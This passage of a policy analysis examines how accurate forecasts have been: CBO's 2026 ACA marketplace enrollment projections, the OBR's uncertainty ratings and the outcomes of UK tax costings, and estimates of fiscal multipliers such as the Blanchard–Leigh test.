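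The National Taxpayers Union made a similar point in *New Report Reveals How Wrong CBO Was about the Individual Mandate*, and argued that CBO's exaggerated estimate of the mandate's effect had helped stop Congress from repealing the law. Later enrolment figures give this criticism some support. Congress cut the penalty to zero from 2019, yet average marketplace enrolment stayed between 9.8 and 10.3 million in every year from 2016 to 2020. If the penalty had strongly influenced marketplace customers, more of them should have left. The evidence is weaker for people with higher incomes, many of whom bought insurance outside the marketplaces.

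Blase also worried that rising premiums would drive out healthy customers until the market became unstable. Stable enrolment up to 2020 suggests this did not happen nationally, probably because the tax credit rises with the premium and protects most customers from increases.

In a post for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, Blase wrote that forecasters had underestimated premium increases. CBPP replied, in effect, that CBO's 2010 projection was within 1 percent of the actual average premium in 2017. Both claims can be true if premiums started lower than CBO expected and then rose faster.

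CBPP's other defence is less convincing. It compares CBO's later estimates of federal health spending from 2011 to 2020, with the ACA, to CBO's projections from before the law passed, which were higher. But growth in health costs slowed across the whole system, and spending might have been lower still without the law. Crediting the law with the difference is the same mistake as crediting a tax cut with revenue that came from inflation.

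### The end of the enhanced subsidies

Congress made the tax credits more generous in 2021 and later extended the increase to the end of 2025. People with incomes just above the poverty level could get a benchmark plan with no premium. People above 400 percent of the poverty level, who had previously received no credit, paid at most 8.5 percent of their income for a benchmark plan. Average enrolment rose from about 12 million in 2021 to more than 22 million in 2025. The larger credits then expired, and CBO's forecast of the resulting fall in enrolment became the clearest recent test of its model.

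In June 2024 CBO projected average enrolment of 18.9 million for 2026. In February 2026, after Congress and the Administration had made further changes, CBO's *Premium Tax Credit and Related Spending* (2026) put it at 16.9 million, of whom 13.4 million would receive a subsidy. CBO knew by then how many people had signed up, so the second figure was less of a forecast than the first.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, has followed the outcome through several official counts, which measure different things. The table is in millions.

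| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who signed up or were renewed for the year | 24.2 | 23.1 | −5% |
| People with paid coverage in February | 21.8 | 19.2 | −12% |
| Everyone with individual insurance in June, including plans sold outside the marketplaces | 25.2 | 20.5 | −18% |
| Average marketplace enrolment over the year | 22.3 (January to July) | 16.9 (CBO projection) | −24% |

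The marketplaces renew many customers automatically and count them as sign-ups even if they never pay. In 2026 many of them faced a much higher bill. KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) reports that the share of sign-ups with paid coverage in February fell from 90 to 83 percent. In Louisiana, paid enrolment fell by 27 percent although sign-ups rose by 1 percent.

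Early in the year, a Wall Street Journal editorial compared sign-ups with CBO's forecast of 18.9 million and concluded that CBO had greatly exaggerated the damage. ACA Signups pointed out that CBO had forecast the average number of people with paid coverage over twelve months. Enrolment has usually fallen after sign-up, so this comparison would have made almost any accurate forecast look too pessimistic.

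In June, WNYC's *5 million have dropped ACA insurance* made the opposite mistake, overstating the fall by comparing the 24.2 million sign-ups of 2025 with the 19.2 million paid enrolments of 2026. Paid enrolment fell by 2.6 million, or by 2.9 million using the slightly higher 2025 count in KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026). Other early figures also made the national decline look worse than it was. CBS News relayed a report of internal federal data showing that about 21 percent of customers in 30 states had not paid their January premium, and an analyst's finding that Georgia's paid enrolment was down 28 percent in April.

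A premium forecast caused similar confusion. KFF had estimated that subsidised customers would pay 114 percent more on average to keep the same plan. Average payments rose by 58 percent, according to KFF's *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (2026). The two figures cover different groups, and the forecast assumed that customers would keep their plans. Many instead switched to cheaper plans with higher deductibles, and those facing the steepest increases often left the marketplace.

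### How close CBO's 2026 projection is likely to be

The latest figure, from KFF's *Individual Market Enrollment Continues to Fall Through Mid-2026* (2026), is an 18 percent fall in enrolment across the whole individual market. The marketplaces accounted for more than 90 percent of that market in 2025. If marketplace enrolment fell by the same percentage, it was about 18.3 million in June.

A rough check assumes that enrolment was 19.2 million in January and February and then fell by the same number each month. To match CBO's February projection of a 16.9 million average for the year, enrolment would have to be about 17.2 million in June and 14.2 million in December. If it was 18.3 million in June, the same method gives an average of about 18.2 million, which would make CBO's February projection about 7 percent too low and its 2024 projection about 4 percent too high. The result could change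 if more people stop paying in the autumn, or if the marketplaces shrank faster than the rest of the individual market. Full-year figures will not be available until 2027.

A close enrolment forecast would not show that CBO was right about the effect of the subsidies, because the Administration was also removing people it considered ineligible. Nelson, Malani and colleagues argue in *ACA Exchange Enrollment in 2026*, a report from the Department of Health and Human Services, that these removals account for the entire fall of 2.9 million. Paragon Health Institute, the think tank where Blase now works, agrees.

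They have evidence of improper enrolment. Brokers earned commissions for signing people up to free plans, sometimes without their knowledge, and 40 percent of people in one group of free plans made no medical claims in 2024. But to estimate how much enrolment was improper, they take enrolment in 2025, subtract the 2019 level and the number of people they think moved from other insurance or from being uninsured, and count everyone left over as suspect. Any error in those estimates therefore changes the result. They then attribute the whole fall in enrolment between the two Februaries to improper enrolees being removed or kept out, so their method counts no one as having left because of the price.

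Other evidence suggests that price mattered. Sign-ups fell by 44 percent among people with incomes between 400 and 500 percent of the poverty level, who lost their credit altogether. This group made up 3 percent of sign-ups in 2025 but 27 percent of the decline. New Mexico replaced the lost federal money in full and was the only state where paid enrolment rose, by 14 percent.

A popular comparison between states does not show whether lower subsidies or fewer improper sign-ups caused the fall in paid enrolment. It fell by 15 percent in states that use the federal website and by 6 percent in states that run their own marketplaces. Several of the states with their own marketplaces added subsidies, but only the federal platform let brokers skip identity checks, so either cause would produce a larger fall in states that use it. Both probably contributed, but the available figures do not show how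 much each did.

### What nobody yet knows about the uninsured

The number of uninsured people, the forecast most people care about, depends on why enrolment fell. Removing a phantom enrolee from the marketplace doesn't make that person uninsured, because they either had other insurance or never knew about the plan. A family that can't afford its premium may well become uninsured. CBO could therefore be nearly right about enrolment and far off on the number of uninsured people, the reverse of what happened after 2010.

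The Century Foundation's *CBO Reaffirms Forecast of a Dramatic Reduction in Health Coverage* reports that CBO expects 3.4 million more uninsured people in 2026 than in 2025, rising to 7.5 million more in 2027. These figures include the effects of other policies, such as changes to Medicaid.

The best early evidence is a KFF survey from February and March, in which 9 percent of people with marketplace plans in 2025 had become uninsured. Average enrolment was 22.3 million, so that is about 2 million people. This estimate is probably too high if some of the 22.3 million were phantom enrolees, who could not have answered a survey. It leaves out people who dropped out later in the year and people who would have bought a plan in 2026 if the subsidies had continued.

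In *ACA Marketplace Enrollment is Down in 2026*, KFF expects national survey data on the uninsured in January 2027 and data on full-year paid enrolment in July. The survey will show how many more people are uninsured than in 2025. To find out how many lost insurance because the subsidies expired, researchers will still have to estimate how many would have been insured if Congress had extended the subsidies.

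## UK policy costings and their published uncertainty ratings

Like CBO and the JCT, the UK Treasury publishes a point estimate for each measure in a Budget, but the OBR also rates how uncertain each estimate is. It has rated every costing since December 2014.

### How the OBR certifies a costing

The department responsible for a policy drafts the costing, usually HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) for taxes and the Department for Work and Pensions for benefits. Seven to nine weeks before a Budget, the Treasury gives the OBR a first list of the measures the Chancellor is considering. For each one, analysts write a costing note that sets out the policy and estimates its effect in every year of the forecast. They also list the main assumptions and often show how the estimate would change under different assumptions, as the OBR explained in 2025.

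OBR staff question the analysts, and sometimes the officials who will run the policy, and ask for changes until they are satisfied. Complicated measures go to formal meetings called star chambers. The OBR can then certify the costing as reasonable and central, disagree with it, or state that it had too little time or information to judge. If it disagreed, it would use its own figure in its forecast and say so. It estimates any effect on economic growth separately.

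*Anti-avoidance costings*, an OBR working paper (Johal and Sousa, 2016), reports that by early 2016 the OBR had never needed to replace a Treasury figure. The OBR declined to certify only five costings across the ten Budgets and other statements that it lists between November 2017 and November 2023. In October 2026 it could not certify one costing because the government changed the details after the deadline.

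A certificate therefore does little to distinguish reliable costings from unreliable ones. Departments may well correct or drop the worst estimates before publication, but outsiders can't see this. The OBR receives many more costing notes than there are announced measures, and it keeps the rest confidential.

Johal and Sousa define a "central" estimate as one where the measure is equally likely to raise more or less than the estimate. The errors in central estimates need not average zero. Suppose a measure is equally likely to raise £50 million, £100 million or £400 million. The central estimate is £100 million but the average is £183 million, so a set of perfectly central costings could still add up to the wrong total.

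### How the OBR rates a costing

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) judges each costing on three criteria: the quality of the data, the complexity of the modelling and how unpredictable people's behaviour is. It identifies which criterion concerns it most and gives the costing an overall uncertainty rating on a six-step scale: low, medium-low, medium, medium-high, high or very high. The OBR calls the ratings subjective. It publishes them all in a database, and has a second database of costings going back to 1970 for taxes and 2010 for spending. Its main forecast document also lists every measure rated high or very high.

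One measure with a high uncertainty rating is the council tax surcharge announced in November 2025. From April 2028, owners of homes worth more than £2 million will pay an extra £2,500 to £7,500 a year. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) forecasts that this will raise £430 million in 2029–30. There is some reason for doubt on each of the three criteria.

- **Data.** Analysts needed to know how many homes are worth more than £2 million. They started with a commercial model's estimates of property values and adjusted them to fit council tax and stamp duty records, as the OBR's *Supplementary forecast information high value council tax surcharge costing* describes.
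- **Modelling.** Multiplying the number of homes in each price band by the charge gives a static yield of about £0.6 billion a year. A small error in valuations can move a home across the £2 million line, where its charge goes from nothing to £2,500.
- **Behaviour.** The OBR assumes that buyers will eventually take the full cost of the surcharge off the price they offer, that prices will bunch just below each threshold, and that some owners will appeal or not pay. These responses reduce the yield by about £0.2 billion. Lower prices also reduce stamp duty and capital gains tax, so the measure costs the government £115 million and £149 million in the two years before it starts.

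Some early evidence points to bunching. Mortgage Introducer's *About 165,000 homeowners to bear brunt of Reeves' 'mansion tax'* cites research by the estate agent Hamptons on the two months after the announcement. Listings between £1.8 million and £2 million rose by 5.6 percent, while new listings between £2 million and £2.2 million fell by 6.5 percent. These figures are based on asking prices over a short period, so they are weak evidence of the eventual yield.

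Thirteen measures in the November 2025 Budget received a high or very high uncertainty rating. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October Budget, lists seven, all rated high. The largest restricts the tax immunity of foreign governments' investment funds and should raise £688 million in 2029–30. The OBR rated it high because it lacked administrative data on the funds' tax and assets, and was unsure how far the funds would rearrange their affairs to avoid the tax.

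Measures against tax avoidance usually get the highest uncertainty ratings, because they target people who already change their behaviour to pay less tax. At each of the four statements from December 2014 to November 2015, the OBR gave one of its three highest ratings to between 67 and 89 percent of these measures, compared with between 20 and 45 percent of other measures.

### What happened to earlier costings

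The OBR doesn't revisit most costings, and by 2016 there were nearly 700 past measures. It has looked most closely at measures against tax avoidance and at HMRC's enforcement work, in which a committee of MPs had taken a particular interest.

Johal and Sousa compiled results for 59 of these measures, announced since 2010. Most yielded close to the original estimate, though more fell short of it than exceeded it. Most differences were within £50 million a year, but many of the measures were small. In 22 of the 50 published costings the paper lists, the predicted total effect was £250 million or less over five or six years. Many of those measures could have raised nothing and still been within about £50 million a year of the forecast.

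The evidence on outcomes was also weak. Few of the evaluations estimated a counterfactual, because several overlapping measures affected the same taxpayers. Johal and Sousa often relied on the judgement of HMRC officials, whose department had written the original costings.

They gave full details of nine measures, including most of those with the largest errors. The table shows the rating on each criterion and the amounts in millions of pounds. A positive error again means an overestimate.

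| Measure | Data | Modelling | Behaviour | Forecast | Later estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Swiss tax agreement | Very high | Very high | Very high | 5,300 | 1,400 | +279% |
| Contractor to find tax credit fraud and error | Medium-low | High | Medium-low | 1,100 | 400 | +175% |
| Live payroll data to check tax credits | Medium | Very high | None | 750 | 450 | +67% |
| Disclosure of accounts in Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man | Very high | Very high | High | 1,050 | 800 | +31% |
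| False self-employment through intermediaries | Very high | Medium-high | High | 2,200 | 1,900 | +16% |
| Upfront payment of disputed tax | Medium | High | Medium-high | 4,700 | About the same | About 0 |
| Pay disguised through trusts | Medium-high | Medium-high | High | 3,800 | 3,900 | −3% |
| General rule against abusive avoidance | Very high | Very high | High | 235 | 260 | −10% |
| Homes owned through companies | Medium | High | Very high | 270 | 900 | −70% |

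Under the Swiss agreement, Switzerland would tax money that UK residents held in its banks and pass on the proceeds. HMRC had no reliable figure for the amount, so its analysts started from a consulting firm's estimate of funds across Western Europe, assumed how much of that money the tax would reach, and cut the result by about 55 percent to allow for people who would move their money or come forward by another route. The largest part, a one-off charge for past tax, was forecast to raise £3.2 billion and raised about £875 million. There was less taxable money than HMRC had assumed, and more of it probably moved to other offshore centres than expected. The £1.4 billion in the table covers receipts up to January 2016, but the forecast ran to 2018, so the final error was probably somewhat smaller.

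The annual tax on homes owned through companies, by contrast, raised more than forecast. HMRC had good data, but it greatly underestimated the number and value of these homes and overestimated how many owners would move them out of companies.

Yields also tended to arrive later than forecast. In the original costings, 54 percent of the total yield fell in the first two years, compared with 44 percent in the revised estimates. The OBR now routinely asks for detailed delivery plans before it certifies measures that depend on new staff or systems.

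A later review, the OBR's *Evaluation of HMRC anti-avoidance and operational measures*, covered 19 measures in six groups, five of which fell short of their estimates by 15 to 65 percent. The OBR had chosen most of these measures because it knew the costings were wrong, so they aren't a representative sample. Of the more than 80 measures it had evaluated by then, about as many did better than expected as did worse, but among those with the largest expected yields, more fell short.

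The OBR found no common cause and concluded that no simple correction would remove this bias. Some of the pattern would appear even if the costings were unbiased. Overestimated measures look larger than they are, so they will be overrepresented in a list of the largest costings. A Chancellor looking for revenue may also choose measures whose yields analysts have overestimated, much as Congress may pass bills that look cheaper than they are.

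### Acting before the tax changes

If a government announces a tax rise months ahead, some people bring purchases or income forward to pay the lower rate, which is called forestalling. In November 2015 the UK government announced a 3 percent stamp duty surcharge on second homes and other additional properties from April 2016. Someone buying a £200,000 flat as a second home could save £6,000 by completing in March.

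The OBR expected some buyers to bring purchases forward to avoid the surcharge, but it acknowledged in *The challenges faced when forecasting SDLT receipts* that they brought forward far more than it had allowed for. The OBR estimated that announcing the surcharge four months in advance cost the government about £300 million, according to Estates Gazette's *OBR warns on pensions effect*.

Forestalling also makes a costing harder to check. Sales bunch just before the change and fall just after it, so first-year receipts understate what the tax will raise in the long run.

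The same problem affected the 50 percent income tax rate introduced in April 2010 on incomes above £150,000. In 2012, HMRC estimated that the rate would raise £0.6 billion in 2012–13, even after removing the effect of forestalling, compared with the £2.7 billion implied by the June 2010 Budget. The OBR's *The additional rate of income tax* attributes nearly all of the change to the assumption that taxpayers would respond more strongly, because the amount of income taxed at 50 percent was only slightly lower than expected.

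HMRC used a taxable income elasticity of 0.45, meaning that when the share of extra income people keep falls by 1 percent, their taxable income falls by 0.45 percent. If the top rate rose from 40 to 50 percent, someone earning £400,000 would keep 50p of each extra pound instead of 60p, a fall of about 17 percent. Their taxable income would therefore fall by 7.5 percent, to £370,000.

static gain = 10% × £250,000 = £25,000

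actual gain = 50% × £220,000 − 40% × £250,000 = £10,000

The behavioural response offsets 60 percent of the static gain, so a modest error in the elasticity has a large effect on the costing. The new figure is also an estimate, which HMRC calculated from the cost of cutting the rate back to 40 percent. The OBR noted that costing the original increase with the same elasticity would have given a higher figure.

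### Sixty-five measures and one tax gap

Since 2025 the OBR has also checked whether its costings of tax compliance measures are plausible in total. It compares them with the tax gap, the difference between the tax people and businesses should pay and the tax HMRC collects. Turner and Garrett (2025), in *Estimating the yield from tax compliance policies*, reported that measures announced since March 2023 should shrink the gap by 0.4 percentage points by 2029–30. The gap had been flat since 2017–18, although governments had announced many such measures in that time.

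A flat tax gap doesn't prove that the earlier measures failed, because the gap might have grown without them. HMRC assumes in its projection that the gap would stay flat without new measures. Even for that, its ordinary compliance work would have to bring in £46.3 billion in 2029–30, 42 percent more than in 2023–24. HMRC planned to achieve part of the increase through higher productivity.

The tax gap is also an unreliable benchmark. In 2025 HMRC raised its estimate of the 2022–23 gap by 0.8 percentage points, twice the expected effect of the new measures.

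By October 2026 the OBR had counted about 65 new measures since the start of 2024, which together should reduce the tax gap by around £8 billion in 2029–30. It lowers individual costings to allow for optimism bias and for attrition, the loss of yield as people find new ways to avoid tax. It still sees risks in both directions, since the tax gap fell quickly in the early 2010s.

Some of these measures can meet their costings without raising much extra tax. Turner and Garrett estimated that only about 12 percent of the money from recent debt collection measures reduces the tax gap. The government would have collected the rest later anyway.

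### Do worse ratings mean larger misses?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether costings with higher uncertainty ratings have larger errors. The nine measures in the table give weak evidence that they do. Six were rated very high on at least one criterion, and their median error was 49 percent, ignoring signs. The other three had errors of about 0, 3 and 175 percent.

This is far from a fair test. There are only nine measures, and Johal and Sousa included them mainly because their estimates had changed a lot. The costings also predate the rating system, so the ratings were assigned afterwards by people who knew how the measures had turned out.

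The contractor measure, which had an error of 175 percent, shows that none of the three uncertainty criteria covers delivery directly. The project started months late, had computer problems and handled only about a quarter of the expected cases in its first year. Uncertainty about its data and behaviour was rated medium-low, and the delivery risk appeared under modelling.

A proper test of the ratings would compare those published since 2014 with what each measure actually raised or cost. The OBR publishes the ratings and the original costings, but not a matching set of outcomes. It mostly re-examines measures that seem off course or that it had identified as very uncertain. A costing with a low uncertainty rating could therefore be badly wrong without anyone noticing, so a fair comparison would need a random sample of measures from each rating.

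In March 2015 the OBR gave a very high uncertainty rating to the costing of a plan to let pensioners sell their annuities (regular incomes bought with pension savings). It warned that few pensioners might be interested and that a market might not develop. The government cancelled the plan in 2016, and the OBR's *Autumn Statement 2016 policy decisions* (2016) notes that the warning about the market had proved correct.

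In November 2025 the government limited the National Insurance relief on pension contributions that employees make by giving up salary. HMRC had no administrative data on these arrangements and relied mainly on an earnings survey that leaves out sacrificed bonuses, according to the OBR's *Supplementary forecast information salary sacrifice costing*. The measure was not among the 13 rated high or very high for uncertainty. Less than a year later the OBR raised its forecast of the measure's yield by an average of £0.4 billion a year for 2029–30 and 2030–31, partly because more people used the arrangements than it had assumed and partly because it expected higher earnings. The revision was about as large as the entire yield of the council tax surcharge, which was rated high.

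### What a verbal rating can tell a reader

The ratings give readers a quick way to find the least certain costings in a Budget, usually with the reasons, and CBO and the JCT don't provide an equivalent. The reasons may be more useful than the ratings themselves. Anyone who read the warning about annuities knew what to watch for, which they could not have learned from a "very high" rating alone.

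The ratings don't come with a range, so a reader can't tell from a "high" uncertainty rating whether a measure expected to raise £430 million might raise £350 million or £100 million. They also don't reflect the amount at stake, so a small percentage error in a large measure with a low uncertainty rating can matter more than the total failure of a small measure with a high one. Nor do they show the likely direction of error, since a central estimate is by definition as likely to be too high as too low. Yet the OBR's reviews found that the largest anti-avoidance measures fell short of their costings more often than they exceeded them.

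Readers also can't combine the individual high and medium ratings into a range for the whole Budget. After the October 2024 Budget, the OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, told MPs that about half of the expected revenue from tax rises was "quite uncertain" because it depended on how a relatively small number of people responded (Uhlig, in *OBR chair warns half of Budget tax revenues 'are quite uncertain'*). That helps, but it doesn't indicate how large the shortfall could be.

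A good numerical range would answer these questions. HMRC's first estimate for the Swiss agreement was a range of £4 billion to £7 billion, and the £1.4 billion raised by 2016 was about a third of the lower end. If analysts overestimate the amount of money in Swiss accounts, the whole range will be too high. Building the range from the errors of similar past costings, as CBO builds its ranges for the deficit, would avoid some of this, but the OBR would first have to collect outcomes for far more measures. An easier first step would be to publish the alternative estimates that departments already include in many of their costing notes. Experiments could test how readers interpret a verbal rating or a range.

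Neither would cover the chance that the government changes its policy. The October 2026 forecast assumes that fuel duty will rise from 52.95p to 60.59p a litre in July 2027, because that is stated policy. But governments have delayed the end of a 5p cut that was meant to be temporary five times, and have not raised the duty in line with inflation since 2011. The OBR estimates that if the duty stayed frozen until 2029–30, borrowing that year would be £4.3 billion higher. That is more than six times the amount that the largest measure it rated highly uncertain is expected to raise in the same year.

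## Forecasts of how budgets affect economic growth

The OBR's costings leave out effects on total national output. It estimates those for the Budget as a whole, using fiscal multipliers. A fiscal multiplier is the change in national output caused by a £1 change in government spending or tax. If the government cuts spending by £1 and output falls by 50p, the multiplier is 0.5.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy produces £1,000 billion a year and would grow by 2 percent if the government changed nothing. The government then cuts spending by £30 billion. A forecaster who uses a multiplier of 0.5 expects the cuts to reduce output by £15 billion and forecasts growth of 0.5 percent. If the multiplier is really 1, the cuts reduce output by £30 billion and the economy shrinks by 1 percent. The cuts also save less than the forecaster expects. If each £1 of lost output costs the government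 40p in lower tax revenue and higher benefit payments, the deficit falls by £18 billion instead of £24 billion.

Forecasters take their multipliers from much the same research, so they can all make this mistake. If ten forecasters disagree about exports and oil prices, those errors will partly cancel out in their average. But if all ten use a multiplier of 0.5, the average will still be about 1.5 points too high, and their agreement will be misleading, as it was with the health insurance forecasts of 2010. A multiplier that is too low makes growth forecasts too high when governments cut spending and too low when they increase it.

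The OBR uses a different multiplier for each kind of measure. The table, from its June 2026 evaluation report, gives the percentage change in output from a measure worth 1 percent of output.

| Measure | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Welfare payments | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Day-to-day departmental spending | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0 |
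| Capital spending | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0 |

The effects fade because the OBR assumes that extra government activity competes with private firms for workers and pushes up wages and interest rates, which shrinks private activity. It assumes the reverse for cuts. If the government cuts capital spending by 1 percent of output, output is 1 percent lower in the first year and 0.83 percent lower in the second, so the cut adds 0.17 percentage points to growth in the second year.

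These multipliers cover only the effect on demand. The OBR separately estimates how a policy changes what the economy can produce, for example by encouraging people to work. Many other institutions combine both effects in one multiplier, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the OBR's.

### Blanchard and Leigh's test

After the financial crisis of 2008 many European governments cut spending or raised taxes, and growth fell well short of forecasts. Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and his colleague Daniel Leigh tested whether the forecasters had underestimated the multiplier. Their test first appeared as a box in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2012). It compares countries:

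actual growth − forecast growth = α + β × planned tightening + other causes

Growth is measured over two years. Planned tightening is the forecast improvement in the government's structural balance (its budget balance without the estimated effects of booms and recessions), as a percentage of potential output. The error is actual growth minus forecast growth, so a negative error means growth was lower than forecast.

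If forecasters use a multiplier of m and the true multiplier is M, each point of tightening lowers forecast growth by m points and actual growth by M points, so β = m − M. β is zero if the forecasters' multiplier was right and negative if it was too low. A shortfall that was the same in every country, such as one caused by a global slowdown, would change α but not β.

The sample was 28 European countries, 26 of which had the necessary data for 2010–11. For those two years Blanchard and Leigh estimated β at −1.1, with a standard error of 0.26. For every extra 1 percent of output by which a government planned to tighten its budget, its economy ended up about 1.1 percent smaller than forecast. They believed forecasters had been using multipliers of about 0.5, which would put the true multiplier at about 1.6. Their estimates of the multiplier ranged from 0.9 to 1.7 across different sets of forecasts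 and versions of the test.

### Objections and replies

In 2015, CPB, the Dutch forecasting bureau, reran the test with revised growth figures and two more periods. The table shows both sets of estimates of β, with standard errors in brackets.

| Years | Blanchard and Leigh | CPB |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | −0.70 (0.19) | −0.67 (0.21) |
| 2010–11 | −1.10 (0.26) | −1.31 (0.44) |
| 2011–12 | −0.47 (0.45) | −0.48 (0.54) |
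| 2012–13 | −0.36 (0.15) | −0.50 (0.29) |
| 2013–14 | | 0.09 (0.28) |
| 2014–15 | | 0.04 (0.93) |

The original result for 2009–2011 held up. It weakened after that, and CPB found no statistically significant effect over 2011–2015 as a whole. The last estimate has a standard error of 0.93, so it is too imprecise to rule out a β of −1. The 2013–14 estimate is more informative, because it makes a gap as large as the one in 2010–11 very unlikely.

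Multipliers may have been unusually large only in the worst of the crisis, or forecasters may have learned from their mistakes. The first explanation has some support. The IMF concluded in 2013 that multipliers are larger when an economy is in a slump, its banks are weak or its central bank has little room to cut interest rates. But CPB noted that the euro area was almost as far below its capacity in the later debt crisis as it had been in 2009.

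*What did forecasters learn during the European sovereign debt crisis* (Górnicka, Kamps and colleagues, 2018) provides more direct evidence that forecasters learned. It works out which multipliers the European Commission used. For countries with excessive deficits, the Commission published one forecast with existing policy and another with the extra tightening it recommended. Dividing the difference in growth by the difference in tightening gives the multiplier, which averaged about 0.25 from 2009 to 2011 and about 0.67 from 2012 to 2015.

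This finding supports Blanchard and Leigh on the direction of the error but not on the size of the true multiplier. Their test measures only the gap between the true multiplier and the one forecasters assumed, so estimating the true multiplier requires knowing that assumption. For example, a gap of 0.7 implies a true multiplier of 1.2 if forecasters assumed 0.5, but 0.95 if they assumed 0.25. Górnicka and colleagues concluded that the true multiplier stayed below 1 even at the height of the crisis.

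According to CPB, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which also publishes forecasts, objected that the result depended on including Greece. Greece planned a very large tightening and had a very deep slump, and with only 26 countries, one such case can change the slope a lot. CPB's rerun doesn't test this objection because it kept Greece in the sample.

The OECD also suggested that the errors arose because forecasters had assumed that the euro crisis would ease and governments' borrowing costs would fall. Governments with the highest borrowing costs were under the most pressure to tighten their budgets, so if those costs stayed high, growth would fall furthest below forecasts in the countries that tightened most. β would then be negative even if forecasters had every multiplier right. Project Syndicate's *Missing Growth Multipliers* raises the similar possibility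 that forecasters did not allow for how slowly economies recover from a financial crisis.

Blanchard and Leigh found much the same pattern in forecasts by the Commission, the OECD and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a private forecaster, so the IMF was not unusual. The similarity is weaker evidence about what caused the pattern, since all these forecasters could have been too optimistic about the euro crisis.

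The Commission's reply, according to Bruegel's *Blogs review* (2012), stressed the difference between permanent and temporary tightening. In many economic models, a permanent spending cut harms the economy less than a temporary one because people expect lower taxes later and spend more now. IMF economists also disagreed with each other. The OBR's 2013 review of the research cites one IMF paper that attributed the errors to over-optimistic forecasts of what economies could produce, and another that put the UK's spending multiplier at no more than 0.2 even in a weak economy.

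The test is good evidence that forecasters in 2010 underestimated the damage from fiscal tightening, but it doesn't establish that the true multiplier was well above 1.

### The OBR's reviews from 2012 to 2017

The UK, one of the countries in the sample, tightened its budget by an average of 1.3 percent of output a year from 2010–11 to 2015–16. The OBR had assumed multipliers of 0.3 to 1 for this programme, and growth was much weaker than it forecast.

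In 2012 the OBR reviewed the research and found its own multipliers "broadly in the middle of a very wide range of views". In 2013 it again found estimates both above and below its own. The OBR's multipliers were therefore typical of the research, but they would still be wrong if most of that research was wrong about a deep slump.

In a 2017 review, the OBR used its own forecast errors to test whether its multipliers were too low. If they were, growth should have fallen furthest short of forecast in the years of greatest tightening. This was true of 2011–12, but otherwise there was little correlation between tightening and the shortfalls. The largest shortfall from the June 2010 forecast came in 2012–13, when the government tightened less and the euro crisis intensified. The OBR found limited evidence that its multipliers were too low, and concluded that weak confidence and scarce credit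 were more likely causes of the shortfalls.

That is a weak test, because it covers only one country and a handful of years. It also compares each year's tightening with the same year's error. If the effects of tightening last longer than the OBR assumes, we would expect a large shortfall in the year after the greatest tightening. One IMF paper in the OBR's 2013 review estimated that the effect reaches its full size in the second year and takes seven years to disappear.

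The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, complained that the OBR used no international evidence on multipliers, although the OBR had discussed the IMF's cross-country results in 2013. The TUC plotted cuts in spending growth against economic growth across OECD countries and got an average multiplier of close to 3. That figure is probably much too high, because weak growth also leads governments to cut spending, and government spending is itself part of national output.

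Forecasters also overestimated productivity growth, an error that had little to do with the multiplier, at least as the OBR defines it. The OBR repeatedly forecast that growth in output per hour would return to about its pre-crisis rate of 2.1 percent a year, but by 2017 it had averaged 0.2 percent over five years. CBO, the IMF and the OECD made similar downward revisions to their productivity forecasts.

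These two errors may be connected. Brad DeLong and Lawrence Summers argued in 2012 that a recession can permanently reduce how much an economy is able to produce, for example because people who lose their jobs also lose skills. If they are right, the effect of cuts made in a slump never fully fades, and the tightening caused some of the weak productivity that the OBR treated as a separate puzzle.

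A British economist wrote in the New Statesman that the IMF, the OBR, the Bank of England and his own institute, the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, had all expected the damage from tightening to be significant but not disastrous.

### The October 2024 Budget

In October 2024 a new government's Budget added £60 billion to spending in 2025–26 and £25 billion to taxes, raising borrowing by £35 billion, or 1.2 percent of output. This time, multipliers that were too low would have made the growth forecast too low.

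The OBR used its published multipliers but reduced the estimated effect on demand by 0.2 percent of output, because the economy was already close to capacity and the extra borrowing was likely to raise interest rates. It also assumed that compensation for victims of the infected blood and Post Office scandals would have half the effect of ordinary welfare payments, partly because it expected people to spend less of a large windfall. It concluded that the Budget would raise output by about 0.6 percent in 2025–26.

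The OBR forecast growth of 2 percent for 2025, but the latest estimate is 1.4 percent. The shortfall is about as much as the Budget was supposed to add. In a preliminary analysis in its June 2026 evaluation, the OBR judged that its multipliers were unlikely to have been too low. The forecast would probably have been even further from the outcome without the OBR's 0.2-point reduction.

### The critics' case

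Before the Budget, the New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, had calculated in *The OBR's fiscal powers need a rethink* (Caddick, 2024) that slightly different assumptions about how spending affects growth would give the Chancellor another £8.2 billion to spend. The UK's fiscal rules apply to the later years of the forecast, when the OBR assumes that most of the boost from extra spending has gone. How quickly multipliers fade therefore matters as much as their initial size.

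After the Budget, the New Economics Foundation (2025) objected that the OBR expected a planned spending increase of 2.2 percent of output to raise output by only 0.15 percent by 2029–30. It wanted the OBR to use a range of multipliers for more detailed categories of spending. Part of the disagreement is about timing, because the OBR estimates that the extra public investment could raise potential output by 1.1 percent in the long run if governments sustain it.

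Rob Calvert Jump of the University of Greenwich and Jo Michell of the University of the West of England sent written evidence to Parliament's Treasury Committee for its review of the OBR's first 15 years. The OBR lists them among the analysts who think its October 2024 multipliers were too low and faded too quickly.

Other witnesses were more concerned with how the OBR chooses its assumptions. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Lydia Prieg, the New Economics Foundation's chief economist, argued that choosing assumptions from the middle of the range in the literature is a value judgment and makes the OBR slow to change. Ben Clift, a political economist at the University of Warwick, said that the few people who make the OBR's main judgments have similar training, and that this shapes their view of multipliers. Prieg wanted the Treasury to produce the forecast and a larger committee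 to scrutinise it, with members who could disagree in public.

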